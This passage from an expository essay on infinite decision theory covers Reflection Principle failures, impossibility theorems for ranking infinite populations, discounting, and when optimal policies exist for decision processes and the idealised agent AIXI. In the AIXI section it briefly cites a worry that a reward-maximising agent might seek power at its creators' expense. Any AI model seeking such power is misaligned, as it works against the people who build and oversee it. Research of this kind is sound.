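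Lin wasted a trip because she refused to part with her St Petersburg ticket. She was comparing a known amount with an infinite expectation, whereas in the two-ticket case both options have finite expectations by the time the agent must choose. Arntzenius and colleagues turn this case into a game with two rounds. You first learn the value of A and may pay a cent to receive B minus A. You then forget A's value, learn B's, and may pay a cent to receive A minus B. Paying looks profitable in each round, but if you pay in both, the differences cancel and you lose two cents.

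The same problem can arise without memory loss. In another version, two friends who will share their winnings sit in separate rooms, and each learns the value of a different ticket. Each then expects to gain by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay, and together they lose two cents. Although their interests never conflict, an agreement to refuse would have to be binding, because each would still expect to gain by breaking it.

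### Three responses

One can require countable additivity, refuse to conditionalise on propositions with probability 0, or accept that rational agents sometimes violate the Reflection Principle. The first two remedies prevent different failures.

| Case | Does countable additivity prevent it? | Does refusing to condition on probability 0 prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and the odd numbers | Yes | Yes, unless the probabilities are infinitesimal |
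| The coin and the integer | Yes | No |
| Gretel's dartboard | No | Yes |
| The two tickets | No | No |

*What is the plausibility of probability?* treats non-conglomerability as absurd, and that absurdity would be enough to justify countable additivity. *On rereading Savage* also calls the loss of countable additivity serious. But Savage knew "of no argument leading to the requirement", and de Finetti objected that countable additivity forces us to put at least 99% of our credence in some finite set of tickets, even in an infinite lottery that seems fair. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) also maintains that natural and consistent judgements can fail to be conglomerable, so we shouldn't rule out such failures in advance.

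Countable additivity also supports theorems about whether to trust one's future beliefs. Weisberg describes one by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which an agent with sufficiently detailed evidence is certain that its credences will converge to the truth. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that countable additivity produces this certainty by giving probability 0 to the situations in which the agent would fail. The agent's confidence in its later beliefs then partly reflects a bias it had from the start. This objection weakens the theorem as a reason for countable additivity, but it doesn't make Gabriel's position more attractive, because an agent that can choose its later credence by choosing which question to ask has little reason to ask one.

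The second response relies on the standard definition of conditional probability, on which the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. This ratio is undefined if B has probability 0. If Gretel therefore has no credences conditional on the dart's hitting a particular line or point, there are none to conflict with her present ones. But some such credences seem sensible. The philosopher Alan Hájek asks how likely a random point on the Earth's surface is to be in the Western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. The answer seems to be 1/2, although the probability that the point is on the equator is 0. Arntzenius and colleagues add that Gretel may actually learn which line the dart hit. Someone who denies her any conditional credence must explain how she should then update, and it isn't plausible that she may believe whatever she likes.

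Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of probability permits a compromise, in which one conditions on a proposition only as a member of a particular partition. One can pair the lines in the left third with the points outside it so evenly that, by this method, Gretel's credence in the left third stays at 1/3 whichever pair she learns. She would then give a single point twice the probability of a whole line. In a different partition, the same point and line could have other probabilities, so her new credence would depend both on what she learned and on what else she might have learned. The compromise preserves the Reflection Principle only by giving up the idea that the same information should always have the same effect.

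Arntzenius and colleagues prefer to accept the failures. They admit it is counterintuitive that a rational agent could foresee which way ordinary learning will move its beliefs, and they call this "a cost of our view". But accepting the failures allows decision theory to still apply to Gretel, whose uncertainty covers a continuous range of outcomes. That is a good reason to accept her violations, since the alternatives either leave her without guidance or make her beliefs depend on an arbitrary partition. It is a weaker reason to accept Gabriel's, because countable additivity prevents them without restricting what an agent can learn. Neither remedy resolves the conflict over the two tickets, which would disappear if utility had an upper bound.

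## Can worlds with infinitely many people be ranked?

An upper limit on utility would remove the conflict over the two tickets, but even a strict limit on how good one life can be doesn't keep the total finite when we add up the value of infinitely many lives. The lives aren't weighted by shrinking probabilities, so if each is worth 1, the total is infinite.

### Pareto against impartiality

In a finite population, ranking worlds by total welfare satisfies both the Pareto principle and impartiality. Under the Pareto principle, a world is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for none. Under impartiality, rearranging the same welfare levels among people makes a world neither better nor worse. If three people have welfare levels of 5, 2 and 1, the total is 8. Raising the 1 to 3 increases the total to 10, while rearranging the original levels among the three people leaves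 it at 8.

Now suppose there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world, every even-numbered person is happy, with welfare 1, and everyone else has welfare 0. In another, only the multiples of four are happy. The first world is better by Pareto, because persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in it and nobody is worse off. But rearranging the welfare levels of the first world can produce the second. Person 4 gets the welfare of person 2, person 8 that of person 4, person 12 that of person 6 and so on, and everyone else gets one of the zeros. The two worlds are therefore equally good by impartiality.

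With 12 people, six are happy in the first world and three in the second, so rearranging them can't turn one world into the other. Only an infinite group can be matched one to one with just part of itself.

This rearrangement affects infinitely many people. If impartiality covers only rearrangements among finitely many people, it no longer conflicts with Pareto. This weaker principle, finite impartiality, still forbids favouring one stranger over another.

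### What finite impartiality rules out

Economists have studied what rankings can satisfy both Pareto and finite impartiality. A complete ranking places one of any two worlds above the other or ranks them equal. Peter Diamond published the first of the main theorems in 1965, and Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra published the second in 2003. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) and *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) prove the others. Some of the theorems need only a weak form of Pareto, which applies when many people gain.

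| Theorem | Possible welfare levels | Pareto applies if nobody loses and | What can't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | All numbers from 0 to 1 | Someone gains | A complete, continuous ranking |
| Basu and Mitra | Two are enough | Someone gains | A numerical score for every world |
| Zame | All numbers from 0 to 1 | Everyone gains | A complete ranking that someone could define and prove to satisfy both principles |
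| Lauwers | 0 and 1 | Infinitely many people gain | A complete ranking with an explicit description |

Continuity in Diamond's theorem means roughly that rankings don't jump when everyone's welfare changes by a tiny amount. Suppose that Ann has welfare 0 and that, for every fraction from 0 to 1, someone else has that much welfare. Ann takes the 1, the person who had 1 takes 0.999, and so on down to the person who had 0.001, who takes Ann's 0. Only 1,001 people have exchanged places, so by finite impartiality the new world is exactly as good as the old one, and nobody has lost more than 0.001. With a million steps, nobody loses more than a millionth. As the steps shrink, these worlds approach one in which Ann has 1 and nobody has lost anything. Continuity implies that this limit is no better than the original world, but Pareto implies that it is. In a finite population, the losses couldn't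 all become arbitrarily small. If Ann gained 1 by exchanging places with 100 others, at least one of them would lose 0.01 or more.

Basu and Mitra dropped continuity but required a score for each world. Each person is assigned a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every fraction is used. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let W(p) be the world in which exactly the people with fractions below p are happy. Making one more person happy must raise the score, which leaves a gap between the score of W(p) and the score of the improved world. If q is greater than p, infinitely many people have fractions between p and q. So after swapping at most one pair of people, everyone who is happy in the improved W(p) is also happy in W(q), along with infinitely many others, and W(q) must score above the gap. Each real number therefore has its own separate gap, which is impossible for the same reason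 that no utility function represents Debreu's lexicographic ranking.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings without scores exist. His proof starts with a partial ranking, which puts one world above another if, after finitely many people in it trade places, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The axiom of choice then guarantees that the remaining pairs can be ranked consistently, but it provides no rule for ranking them.

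Zame showed that this reliance on the axiom of choice is unavoidable, because a weaker axiom that suffices for almost all of formal economics isn't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. For the main step of the argument, suppose that each person is either happy or unhappy, that coin tosses determine which in each of two worlds, and that there is a definite probability that the first world is better. Rearranging finitely many people never changes which world is better, so by a theorem about events of this kind, the probability must be 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second world is equally likely to be better, so both probabilities are 0 and the worlds are almost certainly equally good. Reversing person 1's coin in the first world leaves that world just as random, so the altered world is almost certainly as good as the second too. The original and altered worlds would then be equally good,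 although person 1 is happy in only one of them. So these comparisons can't have definite probabilities under a ranking that satisfies both principles, but for any ranking that one could explicitly define, the axioms don't rule out that they do.

The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared this kind of existence proof to learning that a treasure exists without learning where it is. Lauwers repeats the comparison and adds that nobody will ever find this treasure.

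Zame also concluded that almost all pairs of worlds must be tied or incomparable. Greinecker and Nielsen refuted this in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by proving that some complete rankings satisfy both principles and leave almost no ties. Nobody could use such a ranking to compare worlds, however. Zame's mistake doesn't affect the results in the table.

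### Can a finite act make any difference?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more practical problem, which he called infinitarian paralysis. If the world already contains infinite good, adding a finite amount leaves the total infinite. If it contains infinite bad as well, the total is undefined before and after. A theory that judges acts only by total value would then treat helping people and harming them as equally good.

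Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, points out that our own world may contain infinitely many people. One widely accepted physical theory implies that the universe will last forever, and another that it contains infinitely many regions beyond the part we can observe. Both predict infinitely many copies of any small event, including any pleasant experience. The problem affects more than strict utilitarians. Suppose you can rescue either one stranger or five others. Many moral theories hold that, if no rights or promises are involved, you should save the five because that does more good. But if infinitely many other people have good lives either way, comparing the totals doesn't show that saving the five does more good.

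A natural repair is to count only the difference an act makes, by comparing the two worlds person by person and adding up the differences. Saving the five instead of the one makes a difference of −1 to one person, +1 to each of five and 0 to everyone else, for a sum of 4. This sum doesn't depend on the order of counting or on the infinite value elsewhere.

This repair works for any act that affects finitely many people. Wilkinson's Firing Line is a harder case. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. Among the first ten people, choosing every fifth saves persons 2, 4, 6 and 8 but kills person 5, and person 10 dies either way. If you count along the line, the balance rises by 3 for every ten people. But there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so you can also count two losses for each gain: persons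 5 and 15, then 2; persons 25 and 35, then 4; and so on. This order includes everyone affected, but the balance falls without limit. A rule that requires the same answer in every order therefore can't rank the two options.

### The limits of adding up differences

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, show that this failure to rank some worlds has a deeper cause. Their impartiality principle, Permutation Invariance, requires that if one world is better than another, it remains better when people's places are rearranged in the same way in both, even if infinitely many people move. This doesn't conflict with Pareto, because it doesn't require a world to be as good as its own rearrangement.

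It does conflict with completeness, as the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in 2018. Suppose only the even-numbered people are happy in one world and only the odd-numbered people in another. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. If they are equally good, making person 2 unhappy must leave the even world worse than the odd one. But swapping 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8 and so on still turns each into the other, so neither can be better. The original worlds therefore can't be equally good either, which makes them incomparable. With finitely many people, the second swap would fail because there would be too few happy even-numbered people to match the odd ones.

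Goodman and Lederman prove that if everyone's welfare is either 0 or 1, any rule that ranks a pair of worlds the sum of differences leaves unranked violates Pareto or Permutation Invariance. The result extends to worlds that each contain finitely many welfare levels, given a further axiom: if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are averaged, person by person, with the same third world.

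That axiom is controversial because it rules out valuing equality. Suppose that giving two people 1 and 0 is as good as giving them 0 and 1. Averaging each outcome with the second gives ½ and ½ in the first case, and 0 and 1 in the other. The axiom implies that these averages are also equally good, so an equal split is no better than an unequal one.

When a single world contains infinitely many welfare levels, a rule can sometimes rank worlds that the sum of differences leaves unranked. Suppose infinitely many people have 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, while others have 0 in the first and 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in the second. The total gains and total losses are both infinite, so the sum of differences does not rank the two worlds. But Goodman and Lederman construct a rule that ranks the first world higher and still satisfies all three axioms. They leave open whether there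 is a most decisive rule for worlds with infinitely many welfare levels.

### Comparing running totals

An older approach adds up welfare in a fixed order, usually generation by generation. Under the overtaking rule, one world is better than another if its running total is higher from some point on. In Firing Line, this rule favours letting every fifth person die, because that option's running total soon becomes higher and stays higher.

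The ranking depends on the order in which people are listed. If two losses follow each gain, letting every second person die ranks higher instead. A variant called catching up requires only that the running total is never lower from some point on. If the odd-numbered people are happy, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. If the even-numbered people are happy, they are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and so on. Catching up therefore ranks the first world higher, but swapping the numbers within each pair reverses the ranking. Both rules violate Permutation Invariance. Goodman and Lederman note that ordering people by time isn't enough if infinitely many people live in a single generation.

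Overtaking can also favour early benefits. Suppose that in one world the first person gets 1 and everyone else gets 0, while in another people get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Both totals are 1, but the second world's running total is always lower, so overtaking ranks the first world higher.

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no score can represent the rule either. An ultrafilter, which *Evaluating the Infinite* uses to give infinite worlds hyperreal values, can make the rule complete. The odd world is ahead of the even world at every odd position and level with it at every even one. If the odd positions form a "large" set under the ultrafilter, the odd world is better, and otherwise the worlds are tied. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of ultrafilter, and no moral consideration seems to favour one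 choice over another.

*Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys these and other rules, including some based on averages. A finite difference doesn't change a long-run average. Saving five people instead of one adds 4/n to the average over the first n people, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so a rule that ranks worlds by their long-run average has Bostrom's problem again.

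### Expanding through space and time

Wilkinson uses distance to fix the order. He imagines a sphere growing around a point in space and time, with time as a fourth dimension. One world is better than another if, wherever the sphere starts, the value inside it is eventually higher in that world and stays higher. In Firing Line, letting every fifth person die passes this test. Lee makes a similar proposal in *A Puzzle about Sums* for physical quantities, such as the total weight of infinitely many objects, which also shouldn't depend on the order of weighing.

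The drawback is that moving people around can make a world better or worse even if nobody's welfare changes. In Wilkinson's example, dancers stand in an endless line. In one dance, every second position has a happy dancer, and in another, only every fourth position does. The same people are happy in both, but they stand further apart in the second. Pareto applied to people implies that the dances are equally good, while Pareto applied to positions implies that the first is better. A theory can't accept both principles, and Wilkinson gives up the one about people.

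Applying Pareto to people leaves Firing Line unresolved. Whichever option one ranks higher, one can move people along the line, without changing how good each position is, so that comparing the options person by person yields a cycle. Even a choice between letting every second person die and letting every ninety-ninth die would have no answer. Wilkinson thinks a moral theory may leave strange hypothetical worlds unranked, but not the options people really face.

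Wilkinson responds to the objection that position is morally irrelevant by arguing that impartiality requires indifference only between benefiting equal numbers of people, and that there are several ways to compare infinite numbers. For example, there are as many multiples of four as even numbers if we match them one to one, but half as many if we compare their density along the line. This answers the objection that the rule isn't impartial between groups of positions. It is less convincing for groups of people, because moving a group's members changes its density, and the dancers would have no reason to complain about standing further apart.

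The simplest version of the rule also fails to rank worlds in some ordinary cases. Suppose a family will celebrate Christmas forever and can move house once, even by just a millimetre, with no effect on anyone's enjoyment. A growing sphere that starts nearer the old house reaches each year's celebration slightly sooner if the family stays, so the world where they stay repeatedly goes one celebration ahead and then falls back level. If the sphere starts nearer the new house, the same happens to the world where they move. Neither world stays ahead, and they never stay level, so the rule can't rank them as better, worse or equal.

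In a more serious example, Rita can either finish a paper that will save lives or watch television. Her choice will also change the future in countless accidental ways. Even helping someone across a road delays traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children are born, and those children's lives change others. Suppose these later effects are independent and as likely to be good as bad. If writing the paper saves 1,000 lives, it starts with a lead of 1,000, and each later effect raises or lowers that lead. With probability 1, the lead will keep returning to 0, however large it was at first. The rule then cannot rank the two acts, and paralysis returns for almost every act with endless effects.

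Wilkinson proposes a stronger rule for these cases. The method also assumes that distances between events in space and time are the same for all observers, which is false in relativity. Wilkinson acknowledges this simplification.

Rita doesn't know the later effects when she chooses, so one could compare her prospects instead of the final outcomes. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, explains that one can't calculate an expected value in the usual way without a numerical value for each infinite world. Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham separately proposed taking the expected value at each location and then comparing the results. For Rita, writing the paper is worth 1,000 lives now, and the expected difference at every later location is 0, so the differences add up to 1,000. The advice to write the paper is sensible, but it is odd that she should follow it even though she can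 be almost certain that, by the expanding-sphere rule, the outcome won't be better than if she had watched television. Wilkinson rejects this kind of solution.

### Discounting

An endless future can have a finite total if benefits count for less the later they occur. If each year's welfare counts for 1% less than the previous year's, one happy life a year forever adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. This total is the same whatever order the terms are added in, and an act with finite effects changes it by a finite amount. But as with the charitable fund, growth can outpace the discount. If welfare rises by 2% a year, the sum is infinite.

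Discounting violates even finite impartiality. At 1% a year, a life saved in 500 years counts for about 0.0066 of a life saved now, so saving one person today would be better than saving 100 people then. Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Wilkinson agrees, and adds that discounting by distance in space would favour neighbours over distant strangers.

One could reduce the bias by ranking one world above another only if it has the higher discounted total at every sufficiently low discount rate. This favours the five people over the one, provided they all live at finite distances. But the ranking still depends on the order of the generations. If only odd generations are happy in one world and only even generations in the other, the world whose first generation is happy has a discounted advantage of about 1/2, however low the rate.

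### Accepting incomparability

The remaining option is to accept that two infinite worlds may be unranked, with neither better and the two not equally good. How serious a drawback this is depends on how many pairs are left unranked. Pareto alone doesn't imply that making a million people happy is better than making one person outside that group happy. The sum of differences does, and it compares any two worlds that differ for only finitely many people. For those worlds, it solves Bostrom's problem without using order or position.

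The problem is much worse if ordinary acts affect infinitely many people, as in Rita's case. Askell accepts widespread incomparability, while Wilkinson considers it a reason to let positions matter. The case for letting positions matter is strong in Firing Line, where almost everyone would prefer to let fewer people die in each stretch of the line, but weak for the dancers, who are all equally well off either way. Pareto for people and Permutation Invariance together rule out any ranking of the options in Firing Line, so a rule that respects both judgements must give up Permutation Invariance.

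## Does an ideal learning agent always have an optimal policy?

An agent that never stops acting also has to compare infinite totals of reward. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. This is less objectionable when an agent discounts its own rewards than when it discounts other people's welfare, but even with discounting, an optimal policy doesn't always exist.

### Decision processes

A decision process is a model of an agent that acts step by step. Here, a state is the agent's current situation rather than a way the whole world might be. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of its discounted rewards.

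Suppose a factory owner has a machine that is either working or broken. Running a working machine hard earns 10 per step but breaks it half the time. Running it gently earns 7 per step and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing for one step while the owner repairs it. A fixed rule chooses the same action whenever the agent is in the same state, so the owner has two fixed rules, always hard and always gentle. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a machine that starts out working, always gentle is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 and always hard is worth about 69.

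If there are finitely many states, and finitely many actions in each, some fixed rule is always optimal, as Hordijk (1973) notes in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*. Light (2023) gives a short proof in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*. It starts from any guess at the value of each state. For each action, it adds the reward to the discounted average value of the next state, and the highest sum becomes the state's new guess. If two sets of guesses differ by at most 10, they differ by at most 9 after one round, because the old guesses are multiplied by 0.9 in calculating the new ones. All guesses therefore converge to the same values, and no policy can earn more. Starting from 0 for both states of the machine, the guesses become 10 and 0, then 16 and 9, and eventually approach 70 and 63. Since each state has finitely many actions, one of them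 attains the highest sum calculated from the limiting values, and the fixed rule that always takes that action earns exactly those values.

In finite problems, one fixed rule is also optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, according to the lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality*. For example, running the machine gently is best for every factor above 6/7, so a patient owner doesn't need to choose an exact factor.

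### Infinitely many actions or states

Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (1975) describes a problem with only three states but infinitely many actions and no discounting. At each step the agent chooses a probability a of winning a prize of 1 and a probability b of winning a prize of 2, where a must be at least b². If it wins neither, it chooses again. If the agent always chooses b = 0.1 and a = 0.01, its expected prize is 0.21/0.11, or about 1.91. With b = 0.01 and a = 0.0001, it is about 1.99. As b approaches 0, with a = b², the expected prize approaches its supremum of 2, but at a = b = 0 the agent waits forever and wins nothing.

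The set of actions in this example is compact and the reward at each step is continuous, but the total reward still jumps at the limit. Discounting removes the jump by reducing the value of rewards that come after long waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best choice of b is about 0.15, which gives a value of about 1.77.

There may also be no optimal policy when the agent has only two actions but infinitely many states. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) recounts an example that David Blackwell published in 1967. In state n, the agent can collect 2ⁿ − 1 and finish, or take an even chance of moving to state n + 1 or ending with nothing. In state 3, collecting at once yields 7. Waiting one step before collecting has an expected value of half of 15, or 7.5, and waiting two steps has an expected value of a quarter of 31, or 7.75. Each further step of waiting brings the expected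 value closer to the supremum of 8, which no policy reaches.

In this problem, every fixed rule falls short of the supremum by at least 1 from some state. A rule that never collects earns nothing. Any other rule collects in some state n, where it receives 2ⁿ − 1 although the supremum is 2ⁿ. An agent that remembers where it started can wait ten steps and then collect, which always leaves it only 1/1,024 short of the supremum.

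A fixed rule of waiting until state 10 and collecting there or in any later state still earns at least 99.9% of the supremum wherever the agent starts. Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, proved a more general result. If there are countably many states, no reward is negative and the supremum is finite in every state, then for any chosen percentage, some fixed rule comes within that percentage of the supremum from every state. This can fail when there are uncountably many states. Ornstein constructed a problem in which the agent can make its chance of reaching a goal as close to 1 as it likes from any starting state, but every fixed rule has less than a 50% chance of reaching it from some state.

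If the supremum is infinite, memory can matter even more. In an example from *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972), an agent earns 1 on each visit to state 1. From any state it can move up to the next or try to return to state 1, and a failed attempt ends the process. An attempt from state n fails with probability 1/(n + 1)². Every fixed rule has a finite expected total. For example, an agent that always tries to return from state 100 visits state 1 an average of 10,201 times. But an agent that tries to return first from state 1, then from state 2, then from state 3 and so on has a probability of 1/2 of never failing, so its expected total is infinite.

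### AIXI and the delayed button

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised learning agent that doesn't know in advance how its environment works. At each step it chooses one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment, which means roughly every way a computer program could produce percepts in response to actions. Simpler environments start with more weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight. AIXI updates these weights as it learns and follows a policy that maximises expected reward, averaged over all the environments according to their weights.

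AIXI is still a reference point for research on advanced AI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They add that AIXI is optimal on a weighted average across environments, so other agents may do better in particular ones, and that tasks of unlimited length require choosing a discounting scheme.

The finite theorem doesn't cover AIXI. The latest percept may leave out something that matters, so AIXI has to treat its whole history as its state, and there are infinitely many possible histories. An optimal policy still exists with the usual discounted rewards, as Leike and Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

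In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let AIXI pursue other goals by assigning a utility to each entire history, partly because an agent that maximises a reward signal might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. But some utility functions have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can press a button at any step, and only the first press counts. Pressing at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, without discounting, so pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives 0. Ross credits a problem with the same payoffs to a 1966 paper by Ralph Strauch.

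Choosing the action with the higher attainable value at each step finds an optimal policy in the finite discounted case, but not here. Until the agent presses, the supremum of what it can still earn is 1. Waiting leaves this supremum unchanged, while pressing earns less than 1, so an agent using this method waits forever and earns 0.

### Why continuity restores an optimal policy

Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous. Roughly, this means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference. More exactly, for any endless history and any tolerance, there must be a step after which no change to the history alters its utility by more than that tolerance. The button example violates this condition at the history in which the agent never presses. That history is worth 0, but a history that matches it for a million steps and then includes a press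 can be worth almost 1.

The existence proof combines continuity with compactness. For a tolerance of, say, 0.01, there is a number n such that any two histories that agree for the first n steps differ in utility by at most 0.01. If there were no such number, then for every n some pair of histories would agree for the first n steps but differ in utility by more than 0.01. Only finitely many things can happen at the first step, so infinitely many of these pairs would share the same first step. Infinitely many of those would also share the second step, and so on. Together, the shared steps would form an endless history at which utility jumps, which continuity rules out.

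If two policies choose the same actions for the first n steps, whatever happens, then everything that can happen in those steps has the same probability under both. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most 0.01.

Next, take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum, and list all the finite histories. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same action after the first history on the list. Keep only those policies, then do the same for the second history, and so on. The shared actions define a limit policy. For any n, some policies arbitrarily far along the original sequence agree with the limit policy for the first n steps, so the limit policy's expected utility is within 0.01 of the supremum. The same argument works for every smaller tolerance, so the limit policy reaches the supremum.

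In the button problem, the policies of pressing at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on also converge to a limit, the policy of never pressing. The proof fails there because policies that agree for a million steps can still differ in value by almost 1. Assigning utility 1 to never pressing would make utility continuous and give the agent an optimal policy, but that policy would be never to press.

A continuous utility function is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. For example, Fred wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. His utility function is discontinuous because no finite stretch of his answers determines whether he wins, but saying "1" every time is still an optimal policy.

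Even when an optimal policy exists, it can depend on how one interprets AIXI's probabilities. Some programs run forever without producing another percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The missing probability could represent the agent's death or its ignorance. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A safe action pays 1 each time, for a total of 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the payment. If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If stopping means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, it still expects 1 per step after the predictions stop, the lowest reward in the example. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so it is better.

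### Discounting the button

Discounting makes the button's payoff continuous. With a discount factor of g, pressing at step t is worth gᵗ(1 − 1/t). As t grows, this approaches zero, which is the value of never pressing.

Waiting from step t to step t + 1 multiplies the discount by g and raises the reward from (t − 1)/t to t/(t + 1). Waiting is better if gt/(t + 1) is greater than (t − 1)/t, which simplifies to t²(1 − g) < 1. The agent should therefore wait while t is below 1/√(1 − g). If g is 0.99, this limit is 10, and the discounted reward is the same at steps 10 and 11, about 0.814.

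| Discount factor | Best steps (tied) | Discounted value | Payment at the earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 and 11 | 0.814 | 0.9 |
| 0.9999 | 100 and 101 | 0.980 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 and 1,001 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

As g approaches 1, the best step gets later without limit, so no single step is best for every discount factor close to 1. Unlike the factory owner, the button agent has to settle exactly how patient to be before it can choose. If an agent isn't really impatient and uses discounting only to get an answer, that answer depends on an arbitrary value of g.

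This matters less if a near-optimal policy is enough. Pressing at step 200 is within 0.01 of the best for every discount factor close enough to 1. But *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* cites an example by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin, with countably many states and finitely many actions, in which no policy stays within a small tolerance of the best for all discount factors near 1.

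Discounting also fails to guarantee an optimal policy if payoffs grow as fast as the discount shrinks them. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) gives an example that amounts to a button paying (1 − 1/t)/gᵗ when pressed at step t, where g is the discount factor. If g is 0.5, pressing at step 10 pays 921.6, but its discounted value is 0.9, as in the original problem. This can't happen if payoffs are bounded and there are countably many states with finitely many actions in each. By a theorem Blackwell published in 1965, for any discount factor below 1, some fixed rule is then optimal.

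### Unbounded utility and computable environments

Unbounded utility causes a more basic problem than a missing maximum for an agent that assigns nonzero probability to every computable environment. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the expected utilities of such an agent's untried actions are undefined.

In the theorem, an environment is a function that takes the agent's input, a natural number, and outputs a natural number. The agent knows the outputs for finitely many inputs. It assigns positive probability to every computable function that fits what it knows, and a computable function gives a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. Utility depends on the output, and the absolute value of the utility is at least that of some unbounded computable function.

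The proof relies on short programs being able to produce enormous numbers. A 200-bit program, for example, can describe 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If the program's weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, the number multiplied by that weight is still enormous.

To make this general, choose an untried input and number all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any program numbered up to n gives for that input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, a program could look up its own number, calculate the function's value there and return something larger, so B would exceed the function at that number.

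For each program that finishes, one can construct a hypothesis that matches all the known outputs and, for any other input, returns something whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The lower limit on the hypothesis's probability is computable, so one can also compute how large a utility must be for its product with that limit to reach 1. B exceeds this threshold infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

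If no utility is negative, every untried input has an infinite expected utility, while every tried input has a known, finite one. The agent would always prefer an untried input, but it couldn't use expected utility to choose which one. With finitely many hypotheses, every expected utility is finite, but adding more hypotheses can keep changing these values by large amounts. Bounded utility avoids the problem, as it does for the St Petersburg gamble.

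One proposed counterexample has unbounded utility but finite expected utility. It gives hypothesis i a probability of 3/4ⁱ and lets its output, which is also its utility, be at most 2ⁱ, so the expected utility is at most 3. But the example includes only a hand-picked list of hypotheses, while the theorem requires the hypotheses to include every computable function that fits the data. For any function on the list, another agrees with it on every input already tried and returns something far larger elsewhere. The person who proposed the counterexample eventually accepted this objection.

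The example suggests that an agent could avoid the theorem by giving some computable hypotheses a probability of 0, but it could then never come to believe them, whatever it observed. A related criticism is that the agent has to assign the computable lower limit to a program without knowing whether the program ever finishes, so it can't lower a hypothesis's probability just because its utility is very large. This is a fair reason not to apply the theorem to every agent with unbounded utility, but the criticism doesn't apply to agents that weight hypotheses only by simplicity, as AIXI does.

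Standard AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and discounted. Wyeth and Hutter's more general agents also avoid it, because their utility functions must be continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set is always bounded.

### Settling for near-optimal policies

If the supremum is finite, near-optimal policies always exist, such as pressing the undiscounted button at step 100. But as with satisficing, the agent has to commit to a whole policy, or it may wait forever.

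With discounting and bounded rewards, small errors at each step add up to a limited loss. Light's proof implies that if each action falls short of the best by at most 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total loss is at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1. Without discounting, the total has no such limit.

The time at which the shortfall is measured also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 459 carries less than 1% of the total weight. A policy could therefore be within 1% of the best when measured from the start, yet behave as badly as possible after step 459. To prevent this, one can require the policy to be near-optimal after every possible history, with the remaining weights rescaled to add up to 1.

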